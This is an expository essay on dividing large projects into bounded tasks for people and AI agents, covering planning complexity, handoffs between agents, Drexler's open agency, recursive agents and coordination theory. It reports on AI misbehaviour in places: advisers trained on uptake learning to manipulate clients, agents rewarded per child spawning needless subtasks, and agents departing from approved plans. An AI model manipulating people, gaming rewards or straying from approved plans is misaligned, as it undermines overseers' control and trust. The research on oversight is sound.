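The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. They also found that the thrusters had fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because sunlight on the orbiter's lopsided solar array kept turning it. Engineers had planned to cancel the effect by flipping the spacecraft every day, but later decided this was unnecessary, and the navigators never heard about the change. Hiding a design decision is safe only if the people across the boundary don't depend on it, and the navigators depended on this one.

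The team had chances to catch the error. The navigators started using the thruster files in April 1999, and within about a week they could see that something was wrong with the files. They tried to resolve the discrepancy by email instead of filing a formal report. The orbiter's own computer was calculating the pushes in the correct units and sending them to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. They had joined the project shortly before launch and missed its main design reviews.

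A correct interface document was therefore not enough. Someone also had to be assigned to run data through both sides of the interface and compare the result with what the spacecraft did.

### How division shortens a search

Division can also make a plan easier to find. Suppose a plan has 12 steps, with ten choices at each. A computer that checks a million plans per second would need more than 11 days to check all 10¹² possibilities. If the plan consists of three independent parts of four steps each, the computer can search each part separately, checking 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000 candidates in 0.03 seconds. In general, dividing a search of *b*ⁿ candidates into *k* equal, independent parts reduces it to *k* × *b*ⁿᐟᵏ candidates.

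Simon makes the same point with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar needs about 500. Dividing the search helps only because the clicks let the burglar confirm each dial without knowing the others.

Dividing the plan can still reduce the search when the parts depend on each other in a simple way. If the three parts must agree on one choice with ten options, the computer can search all three parts once for each option, for a total of 300,000 candidates. But each additional ten-option choice that the parts share multiplies the work by ten.

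Subgoals can interfere with each other even in tiny problems. The best-known example is the Sussman anomaly. Block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. A robot must build a tower with A on B and B on C. It can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

The goal divides naturally into "A on B" and "B on C". If the robot starts with the first, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If it starts with the second, it puts B on C straight away, but A is at the bottom of the pile and the robot has to undo its work to reach it. The shortest plan takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first and third moves serve "A on B", and the second serves "B on C". A planner that completes one subgoal before considering the other can't find this plan.

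Korf (1985) found a similar difficulty in the 2×2×2 version of Rubik's Cube, where every known method had to disturb pieces it had already put in place. Many problems are easier to divide into separate goals. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner showed that many of the standard test problems for planning programs are easy when the program has only one goal. They also built a planner that often solves problems with several goals by achieving them one at a time.

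### Hierarchical task network planning

Hierarchical task network planners are AI programs that break tasks into subtasks. They use recipes, called methods, for replacing a task with smaller ones. One method for travelling to New York might be to rent a car and then drive. Once the only tasks left are actions that can be carried out directly, the planner searches for an order that satisfies all the constraints.

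Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, proved that no program can decide in every case whether a workable plan exists. A method may lead back to the task it started from, so the tree can grow without limit, and the subtasks of different tasks can be interleaved, as in the block puzzle. They showed that two interleaved tasks could represent two grammars, so that a workable plan exists only if both grammars can generate the same sentence. Computer scientists already knew that no program can always decide whether two grammars share a sentence.

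The problem becomes decidable if no task can lead back to itself, or if the planner has to finish each task before starting the next. Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, worked out how hard each case is. For the simplest kind of problem, in which tasks contain no variables, they give these results:

| | Finish each task before the next | Subtasks may interleave |
|---|---|---|
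| No task leads back to itself | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Tasks may lead back to themselves | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. EXPTIME problems can take time that grows exponentially with their size, and NEXPTIME problems can take that long even for a computer that always guesses right. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) notes that even after a project is fully divided, putting the actions in a workable order is NP-hard. No known method for doing this is fast in every case.

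These results describe the worst cases, and most projects will be easier. Erol and colleagues mention manufacturing as a field where tasks don't lead back to themselves, because workers make components and then combine them. A satellite project is similar, so it will normally fall in the top row. The difference between the columns matters more to a project manager. Erol and colleagues concluded that handling interactions among the larger tasks is the hardest part of this kind of planning.

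### How large each piece should be

As an AI system works through a long job, instructions, results and earlier reasoning accumulate in its context, the text it takes into account at each step. Many models make more mistakes as their context grows. Handing the rest of the job to a fresh agent avoids this, but the new agent has only the information in the previous agent's handoff note. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this trade-off.

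In the model, a job is a chain of *L* steps that must all succeed. A step that fails with probability *ε* has a loss of −ln(1 − *ε*), which is close to *ε* when failures are rare. Losses add up along the chain, and a job with total loss *G* succeeds with probability *e*⁻ᴳ. The attention tax *a*ₜ is the extra loss that a single agent suffers at step *t*, compared with a fresh agent that has just received a note. The handoff tax *h* is the loss from whatever the note leaves out. Handing over after every step beats using one agent when

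*a*₂ + *a*₃ + … + *a*_L > (*L* − 1)*h*.

The attention tax never falls as the context grows. If it eventually exceeds *h*, dividing the work among single-step agents is always better beyond a single crossover length; otherwise, it is never better. Agents that each do several steps can still be better, because they spread the overhead of one handoff over more work. This happens when the total attention tax that a fresh agent avoids over its steps exceeds *h*.

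If each step adds *k* tokens to the context, each note has *s* tokens, and the loss per step rises by *λ* for each token of context, then single-step agents win when

*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*),

and in a long job the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/(*λk*)). Anchan and Sen give an illustration with *k* = 400, *s* = 300, *λ* = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02. Single-step agents then start to win at 22 steps, and the best piece is four or five steps long.

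The model helps explain why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about dividing work among AI agents. Some proved that one agent always does at least as well as several with the same information and computing budget, but they assumed that an agent uses a long context as effectively as a short one. Under that assumption there is no attention tax, so handoffs do harm without any benefit.

Anchan and Sen also discuss an earlier comparison in which it mattered a lot where the task was divided. On a financial task with long price tables, a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while six systems that automatically divided the work gained at most 6.6 points. Dividing a task does little for a model that often fails on the subtasks. The experts' division raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6.

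To test their model, Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, keep the running balance of a ledger. Each transaction took up about 400 tokens, and some referred to earlier ones only by ID number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note. One system used a single agent throughout, while the other started a fresh agent every five transactions.

They first measured the two taxes. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when its context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was above 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, they had agents process twelve transactions and then do the next five twice, once with the full history and once from a note. After allowing for the difference in context length, they estimated a tax of 0.036 per handoff, which lowers the chance of success by 3.5%. From these figures they predicted that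 dividing the work would start to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. They also predicted how often each system would succeed on longer ledgers.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The predictions were all within 9 percentage points of the results, and division did better at all three lengths. The percentages exclude errors on percentage-fee transactions, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too. Division also did better when Anchan and Sen counted only ledgers with exactly the right final balance, with 64% correct against 49% at 20 transactions and 10% against 0% at 100.

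This is good evidence that the trade-off is real, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Anchan and Sen tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so they didn't observe the crossover at 10, and their uncertainty range for it runs from 6 to 27. Their estimate of the handoff tax is so imprecise that the true value could be zero. They also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete, and tested only one model on one task.

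How much a long context hurts performance also depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen separately gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic hardly suffered, but at the longest length, a quarter of its responses left out the answer line that the instructions had asked for. This might not matter to a person reading the response, but a program that relied on that line would have received no answer.

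If a new model loses accuracy a quarter as fast as the previous one when its context grows, the best number of steps per agent doubles under the formula. Better handoff notes reduce that number. Systems that divide work into single steps and vote on each one pass along the complete state of the task to keep the accuracy lost at each handoff near zero. As models get better at using long contexts, developers will have less reason to keep tasks small for the sake of accuracy. The case for small tasks will depend more on whether they make the work easier to check and the limits easier to enforce.

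## Planning and replanning at each level

Every coordinating task needs a plan for dividing its work, and the plan may have to change when new results come in. The example tree has 111 coordinating tasks, so it needs 111 plans. People or AI systems that see only part of the project make most of these plans.

### Drexler's open agency

Suppose AI systems have to design the satellite's battery assembly. Under the arrangement that Drexler calls an open agency, the work would go roughly like this:

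1. Whoever holds the task above states the goal in a prompt, with a budget and a deadline.
2. AI models generate several different plans.
3. Independent critics compare the plans and look for flaws.
4. Someone with the authority to do so chooses a plan or asks for better ones.
5. Agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with its own limits.
6. Separate systems monitor the results, and the coordinator revises the plan if necessary.

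The planning model receives the goal as an input each time, so people can change the goal by writing a new prompt. Other systems have to act on the plans, so the plans must be written out. Drexler suggests rejecting any that are poorly explained, and most of the plans are discarded.

A single very capable model could fill all of these roles, which differ in the information and authority that come with each. The run of the model that proposes a plan needs no tools for carrying it out, and the run that criticises the plan gets no credit if it is accepted, though both may have the same blind spots. Drexler recommends this much structure for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time. He doesn't recommend it for tasks like driving a car, which takes fast decisions by one driver and which a single agent may do well.

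People can't choose every plan in a large project. In his 2019 report, Drexler expects people to hand AI systems the decisions that need great speed, such as launching defensive missiles, but to keep strategic decisions. His reason is that an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer people excellent options. If people chose the plans for the top two levels of the example tree, they would make 11 choices and leave 100 to AI systems. A mistake in some of those 100 could still make the project fail, just as an error at one interface destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter.

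An adviser that is rewarded for results also has a reason to manipulate the client. Let *p* be the chance that the client follows a plan and *v* the benefit if the client does. Training an adviser to maximise the expected benefit, *p* × *v*, rewards exaggeration, because exaggeration raises *p*. Drexler would train it to maximise *v* alone, so that it gains nothing by persuading anyone. He concedes that competition could bring back the manipulation, since clients may prefer advisers that tell them what they want to hear.

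### Engineering design and biomedical research

Drexler describes the stages of an engineering design. Suppose a customer says that a satellite's battery must stay warm in the Earth's shadow. A conversational system turns this into a rough concept, such as a small heater with insulation. A second system turns the concept into a specification, perhaps at least 5°C for 36 minutes on no more than 6 watts, and refines it with the customer. The core of the process is to generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification. Useful designs go into a library. The winning design must pass screening and a comparison with competing designs before anyone builds it. Experience with the finished product informs the next version.

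Drexler points out that human engineers organise their work in much the same way, and that a single all-purpose agent would have to do the same tasks out of sight. The customer can correct the written specification before the search begins, which matters because the search will favour whatever scores well. If nobody wrote down that the heater mustn't disturb the satellite's magnetic sensors, the winning design may disturb them. Drexler would use AI models that predict human approval and disapproval to supply such unstated requirements. But he warns that a system can give people what they think they want and still cause enormous problems.

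His biomedical example adds many people who can say no, including scientists, project managers, competing researchers, reviewers, physicians, patients, citizens' groups, regulators and legislatures. He singles out spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical treatment as areas that need strong human oversight, which the law often already requires. AI systems could help by describing each research proposal's likely consequences for people and by picking out the parts of a long plan that most need a person's attention. Other AI systems could look for harmful effects that the proposers had missed or left out.

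A plan that involved kidnapping test subjects would therefore have to get past several critics and institutions, none of which has curing cancer as its only goal. This is an advantage over giving the whole problem to one agent, but it protects people only if the systems doing the research follow the approved plan.

### Plans as limits on later thinking

A plan is useful partly because it settles questions so that nobody has to reconsider them. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) described a design for an agent with limited capacity to reason, in which a major role of the agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it must do. For example, once the battery team has chosen a cell, the bracket's designer can ignore every bracket that wouldn't fit it. If the team kept ten cells under consideration, the designer might have to design ten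 brackets.

The saving disappears if the team keeps reopening the decision, but refusing to reopen it can be worse. The blanket on Fermi's detector would have been too weak if the engineers had kept to their first design. NASA's planning packages are a compromise between planning everything first and planning as results arrive, because they leave the details of distant work until later.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, compared four ways for AI agents to plan. The first wrote a complete plan and never changed it. The second revised the rest of the plan after each step. The third, a hierarchical method, divided the task into subgoals and gave them to separate workers. The fourth carried out several alternative plans independently and kept the most promising result. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these were the success rates:

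| Benchmark | Fixed plan | Revised after each step | Hierarchical | Several plans tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% |

They also tested two other models. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, revising the plan after each step beat the fixed plan in only 7. The hierarchical method beat both in 9, and the three exceptions were all on Mind2Web. Trying several plans had the advantage of extra attempts. An agent that knew the best method for each task would have done better still, but on three of the benchmarks, retrying the best single method did about as well.

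Replanning made a larger difference in AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps to carry out long tasks. In *TaReD* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues report that an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna finished 29.3% of the tasks when it wrote a complete plan first and 51.3% when it chose each action after seeing the previous result. They suggest that writing the whole plan first left the agent little room to recover from an early error.

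### How a recursive agent works

A recursive agent can divide its task and give the pieces to new copies of itself, which can do the same. Researchers have built several versions. Put together, their main features give this procedure:

1. Read the assignment, including its goal and limits.
2. If the task is simple enough, or no further levels are allowed, do it and return the result.
3. Otherwise, divide it into subtasks and note which ones need results from others.
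4. For each subtask that is ready to start, write an assignment with a goal, the necessary information, the form of the answer and the criteria for success.
5. Start a fresh agent on that assignment, using this same procedure.
6. If the new agent fails or is unsure, try again, change the division or report that the task can't be done.
7. Combine the results and check them against the original assignment.

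The agent that assigns a subtask is the parent, and the agent that receives it is the child. In the design described in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the child's intermediate work is discarded when it finishes, and only its answer goes back to the parent. Each agent's context can therefore stay short even when the whole job is very long, but the parent can't see how the child reached its answer.

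The last step is necessary because the subtasks may all succeed without achieving the goal. In Mao and colleagues' system, the parent judges from the actual results whether it has met its own goal. It also takes back control whenever a child fails, is uncertain or needs a review. The system finished 69.3% of the AppWorld tasks, compared with 46.7% for an earlier recursive agent that divides a task only after failing to do it directly.

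Recursion doesn't explain the whole gain. AppWorld has 457 tools, and the competing agents could use only a selection made at the start, which sometimes left out a tool they needed. The new system could look for more tools while it worked. When Mao and colleagues gave it a fixed selection too, it finished 51.3% of the tasks, the same share as the agent that worked one step at a time without dividing the tasks.

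Limits on each agent may also allow far more total work than they seem to. Suppose each agent may take 20 steps, each step can start one child, and there may be three levels of agents below the first. The tree could then contain 1 + 20 + 20² + 20³ = 8,421 agents, taking up to 168,420 steps between them. If an agent can start many children in one step, even this limit no longer holds. The whole job is bounded only if children share what remains of their parent's budget, so that a parent with 1,000 steps left could hand out no more than 1,000 in total.

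### When deeper recursion helps

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes recursive agents built for texts too long or dense for a model to handle well in one piece. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, split it and send the pieces to other model calls. It can make these calls in a loop, so it doesn't have to write out thousands of assignments one by one.

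They tested it on OOLONG, in which the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list to answer a question, and on a harder version that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. At depth 0 the model can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can divide their work too. The table gives scores out of 100.

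| | GPT-5, entries | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, entries | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

For comparison, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 with the text stored in a file, scored 48.0 on entries and 6.5 on pairs. GPT-5 kept improving with more levels, although most of its gain on entries came from the first level. Qwen3-Coder got worse after depth 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent programming errors, which deeper recursion spread to more calls.

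*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports a similar pattern with DeepSeek v3.2. One level of recursion raised its score on OOLONG from 0% to 42.1%, but at depth 2 models kept making unnecessary calls. On the simple task of finding one phrase in a long text, accuracy fell from 100% to 70% and time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Each condition had only 20 samples and one run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the delay is too large to be due to chance.

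The first division matters a great deal, and the ability to delegate evidently doesn't give a model good judgement about what to delegate. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. It solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive agent and 65.6% when they added hints on how to divide the problems. On the mathematics problems in the set, recursion without hints cut the success rate from 26.0% to 5.6%, and the hints raised it to 32.0%.

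### Training agents to delegate

That judgement can improve with training. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded every agent in the tree for its own task, and could add a bonus for its children's success:

reward = own success + *λ* × (share of its children that succeeded)

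With *λ* = 0.4, an agent that succeeds and has three successful children out of four receives a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. The bonus was used on only one of the three main benchmarks, where the untrained model needed an incentive to delegate. When the bonus rewarded the number of successful children instead of the share, the agent learned to start many children on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed.

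They compared the recursive agents with single agents that had also been through reinforcement learning:

| Task | Single agent | Recursive agent | Time taken by recursive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting puzzles | 20% | 88% | 2.5 times faster |
| Questions about long transcripts | 0.203 | 0.320 | 14 times slower |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 18 times slower |

The figures for the transcripts are average scores out of 1, and the times cover only tasks on which both agents had some success. In the puzzles, an agent has to make an item from ingredients that it may first have to make from other ingredients, so the task already divides into a tree of subtasks. Many branches are independent, and 83.9% of the delegated jobs ran at the same time as others. In the web research only 1.6% did, because each search usually depended on the answer to the previous one. The research result comes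 from just 50 questions.

The children's work is hard to judge because the agents invent their own subtasks and there is often no answer key. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the parent wrote a short list of success criteria, with weights adding up to 1, before the child started, and couldn't change it afterwards. For the battery bracket, the criteria might be that it fits the bolts (0.5), meets the mass limit (0.3) and comes with complete drawings (0.2). A bracket that fully meets the first two and half meets the third would score 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. A child that doesn't complete its task scores zero, whatever it did along the way.

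Models need training to write useful criteria. Lyu and colleagues ran the same subtask several times, used an outside check to identify the successful attempts, and rewarded criteria that ranked those above the failures. They also rewarded parents for delegating substantial parts of a task that was eventually solved. The results below are average success rates on crafting puzzles and on text games that require coordination.

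| | Crafting | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no extra training | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Allowed to delegate, no extra training | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Trained with Gandhi and colleagues' method | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Also scored by untrained criteria | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Full method | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Delegation alone helped very little. Writing the criteria in advance prevents the parent from adjusting them to suit what the child produces, much as Fermi's engineers specified how to verify a requirement before building the part. But the same model writes the criteria, does the work and scores it, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that its scores could diverge from real success. They tested one small model on two artificial benchmarks, so larger models on real projects may behave differently.

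### Checking a plan before execution

A flaw in a plan is usually easiest to fix before anyone acts on it. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested teams in which one model planned and another carried out the plan, then added a checker between them. The checker looked for missing steps, steps the executor couldn't carry out and steps in the wrong order. It approved the plan unless it found a specific defect, and could send a plan back at most twice.

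On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tasks with many tools, they kept MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor and varied the other two roles:

| Planner | No checker | GLM-5.1 checks | GPT-5.4 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 was the better planner of the two. As a checker, it raised the score of GLM-5.1's plans by almost 14 percentage points but did not improve its own, while GLM-5.1 made GPT-5.4's plans worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a checker is worth having only if it could plan better than the planner. The best team cost $0.039 per task, compared with $0.070 when GPT-5.4 both planned and checked, because checking a short plan takes less work than writing one.

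So the critics in Drexler's proposal need to be competent as well as independent, because a weak critic with the power to send plans back can do harm. Asking a critic for an overall mark may not help either. When Oota and colleagues had an AI judge rate plans from 0 to 3, the ratings hardly predicted success, with correlations no higher than 0.18. Most of the average ratings were above 2.4, so the judge may have seen little difference between the plans. A critic that looks for a specific defect gives the planner something to fix.

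### Whether agents follow their plans

An approved plan offers little protection if the agent does something else. Oota and colleagues had agents write a plan, then gave it to the same model to carry out one action at a time. A program counted a run as following the plan if the agent carried out all the checkable steps in order, even with extra actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On WebArena, the fourth, the range was 42% to 68%.

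Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These percentages are rough, because the program's verdicts agreed only modestly with those of two human reviewers, who agreed with each other only about as well.

Departing from a bad plan can be sensible, and the agents weren't necessarily hiding anything. But given this evidence, someone who approves a ten-step plan shouldn't expect the agent to carry out those ten steps.

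Software can enforce the order by giving the agent one approved step at a time. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 48.0% of the time when it had its plan to read but wasn't made to follow it, 55.6% when software enforced a fixed plan, and 84.0% when software enforced a hierarchical plan. Following the plan therefore explains part of the improvement, but the kind of plan matters more. Even with enforcement, agents completed every part of their hierarchical plans in only 30% to 41% of tasks before reaching their limits.

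This kind of software controls only which step comes next. The agent still chooses its actions within a step, so a step such as "obtain test data" leaves it plenty of room to do something nobody approved. Smaller steps leave less room, but they make the plan longer and give the critics more to read.

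## Coordination as a bounded task

After someone approves a plan for the satellite's battery assembly, people or AI systems still have to make the bracket, heater and wiring fit together. If that required knowing nearly everything about all three parts, each coordinator would need the combined knowledge of everyone below, and the top coordinator would have to understand the entire satellite. The case for bounded tasks therefore depends on whether coordination can itself be a task of modest size.

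### What a coordinator does

Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". If two activities don't depend on each other, there is nothing to coordinate. They list common kinds of dependency and some ways to manage each kind. Applied to the satellite, their list looks roughly like this:

| Dependency | Example | Ways to manage it |
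|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Every part adds to the satellite's mass | Budgets, priority order, bidding, a manager's decision |
| Task assignment | Several engineers could design the heater | The same, since an engineer's time is a shared resource |
| Prerequisite | The bracket's designer needs to know which cells the team has chosen | Sequencing, notification, tracking |
| Usability | The wiring has to fit the battery's connector | Standards, asking the users, designing with them |
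| Simultaneity | Two teams have to attend the same vibration test | Scheduling, synchronisation |
| Task and subtask | The parts together have to keep the battery warm | Choosing goals, dividing the task |

A coordinator can handle most of these without doing the engineers' work. Dividing a mass budget or booking a test chamber doesn't require the ability to design a heater. Choosing the subtasks is harder, because a coordinator who knows too little about heaters may divide the work in a bad place.

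Malone and Crowston took examples from companies, markets and computer systems. They warned that human managers sometimes draw staff and money away from more useful work to increase their own power, whereas a programmer usually has complete control over a program module's incentives. The point about programmers was a fair description of most software in 1994, but developers don't write an AI agent's aims line by line.

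Drexler treats coordination as one of the services that AI systems can provide. He argues that knowledge comes in clusters. A company that builds and runs a chemical plant needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, financial managers and people who deal with customers, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. Managing across these jobs requires some knowledge of each, but he thinks a manager's knowledge has "only limited overlap" with the specialists'.

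One of his examples is a 2017 translation model in which a managerial component sent fragments of sentences to a few small networks it chose from a pool of thousands. The networks came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning during training, although nobody had assigned them specialities. This shows that a coordinator can be much simpler than the system it manages, but the component did only one job in the table, task assignment. It didn't have to negotiate a mass budget or detect conflicts between designs.

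### How much coordination a large project needs

In the example tree, 1,000 leaf tasks in groups of ten need 111 coordinating tasks, each covering ten subtasks. Without groups, every worker might have to reach agreement with every other, which would make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs.

With groups, each worker, and each coordinator at every level, has to agree only with the nine others in the same group. A group of ten contains 45 pairs, so the 111 groups contain 111 × 45 = 4,995 pairs, a hundredth as many as without groups. Of these, 4,500 are pairs of workers and 495 are pairs of coordinators.

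For *N* leaf tasks in nested groups of *b*, there are *b*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs inside the groups, compared with *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs in all. Doubling the size of a project roughly doubles the pairs inside groups but quadruples the total. There is about one coordinating task for every *b* − 1 leaf tasks, so with groups of ten, coordination adds about 11% to the number of tasks, whether the project has 1,000 leaf tasks or a million.

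On these figures, the person or AI system at the top has no more to coordinate than anyone else in the tree. But the calculation leaves out the 495,000 pairs of workers in different groups, so it works only if few of those pairs need to coordinate.

### When the top task stops being small

Suppose each leaf task depends on one other leaf task, and the lowest coordinator above both has to settle that dependency. If the two tasks are always in the same group, each of the 100 lowest coordinators settles ten dependencies and the coordinators above them settle none.

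Now suppose that the other task is equally likely to be anywhere in the project. Of the 999 possibilities, 9 are in the same group, 90 are elsewhere in the same main branch, and 900 are in a different main branch. The top coordinator therefore has to settle about 901 of the project's 1,000 dependencies, even though it still has only ten direct subtasks.

Most projects will fall between these extremes. The table shows how many dependencies each coordinator would settle if the lower levels passed a fixed share upward:

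| Share passed up | Each of the 100 lowest | Each of the 10 in the middle | The one at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 20% | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 250 |
| Random partners | 0.1 | 9 | 901 |

With groups of ten, each level must settle about nine in ten of the dependencies that reach it to keep the work per coordinator from growing at higher levels. For groups of size *b*, the share passed up must be no more than 1/*b*. If it is twice that, the load per coordinator doubles with each level up. This turns Simon's idea of weak links between subsystems into a numerical requirement, which is harder to meet in larger groups.

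Budgets and standards make the requirement easier to meet. An extra kilogram in one part of a satellite leaves less for every other part. If each coordinator divides a mass budget among ten subtasks, nobody has to negotiate with 999 other workers. One rule can also settle which units the whole project uses, provided someone checks that people follow it.

Dependencies that need individual decisions are harder to keep from reaching the top level. Workers in different branches could settle them directly, but others who need to know may not find out, just as the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators never heard that engineers had dropped the daily flips.

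A fast AI orchestrator might be able to settle 901 dependencies. Its task could still have a deadline, a budget and a clear end, so it would be bounded in Drexler's sense. But the orchestrator would need detailed information from every branch and authority over all of them, so dividing the project this way would still require one system to have a broad view of it.

### What gets lost between levels

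Each level of coordinators also adds a chance of misunderstanding. The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If this fraction is *α* at each step and an instruction passes through *k* steps, then the share that survives is

*A* = *α*ᵏ.

An instruction from the top of the example tree takes three steps to reach a leaf task. If *α* = 0.9, about 73% (0.9³) of the original intention remains at the leaf.

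van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out Williamson's reasoning at length. He relied partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on stories and drawings one after another. In one case, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing of an owl, and by the end it was recognisably a cat. Williamson also pointed out that a busy executive can't learn about new parts of a growing firm without giving up some detail about the old ones. Control would therefore decline even if every subordinate shared the executive's aims, and he concluded that this limits how large a firm can usefully become.

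Larger groups need fewer levels. With groups of 32, instructions can reach 1,000 leaf tasks in two steps, and at 90% fidelity per step, 81% of an instruction survives (0.9²). But a coordinator with 32 subtasks has less time to explain each one. If fidelity per step falls below about 85%, the flatter tree preserves less of the instruction than three steps at 90%.

Economists have disputed the theory. Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring could let an organisation grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. According to Calvo and Wellisz, hierarchy sets no limit on a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is watching them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, objecting that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original.

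That objection is sound when each person hears only from the person above. In an engineering project, though, someone near the bottom can often read the original requirement, and testers can compare the finished part with it. Organisations also tend to pass on targets for results more reliably than instructions about how to behave. The 90% figure is only an illustration, and a project with good written requirements may do much better.

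AI agents can copy an instruction word for word, so they lose meaning mainly when they summarise or interpret. Anchan and Sen's ledger agents lost an estimated 3.5% of their chance of success per handoff, a rate that would leave about 90% of it after three handoffs. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) examined a longer chain by simulating a year at a software company with 15 agents in three tiers: a boss, managers and workers. The agents turned yearly goals into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. Another AI model wrote a checklist for each monthly and weekly plan and judged how much of it the agents completed.

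| Model | Weekly items, on time | Weekly items, eventually | Monthly items, on time | Monthly items, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 99% | 82% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 93% | 75% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 95% | 77% | 91% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 58% | 68% | – | – |

GLM-4-Flash couldn't produce monthly plans that were structured enough to assess, and Llama 3.1 70B couldn't produce such plans for either the week or the month. The agents completed a larger share of the weekly plans than of the monthly ones, which fits the idea that intentions fade over a longer chain. But monthly plans also cover more work over a longer time, so the gap doesn't measure the loss per level. All of these models are old, and it is easier to declare simulated office work finished than a satellite.

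### Passing up only the hard cases

Williamson worried that executives would lose touch with the detail of the work. The economist Luis Garicano, in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), explained why they may not need most of that detail. In his model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the others up to a specialist, who solves some and passes up the rest. People at the top therefore spend their time on rare, difficult problems.

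Let *s* be the share of problems that workers pass up, and let *h* be the time a manager needs for each of them, compared with the time a worker spends on an average problem. One manager can then serve about

*n* = 1/(*hs*)

workers. If workers pass up one problem in ten and the manager spends as long on each as a worker does on an average one, the manager can serve ten workers. If the workers learn to solve 95% of the problems themselves, the number rises to twenty.

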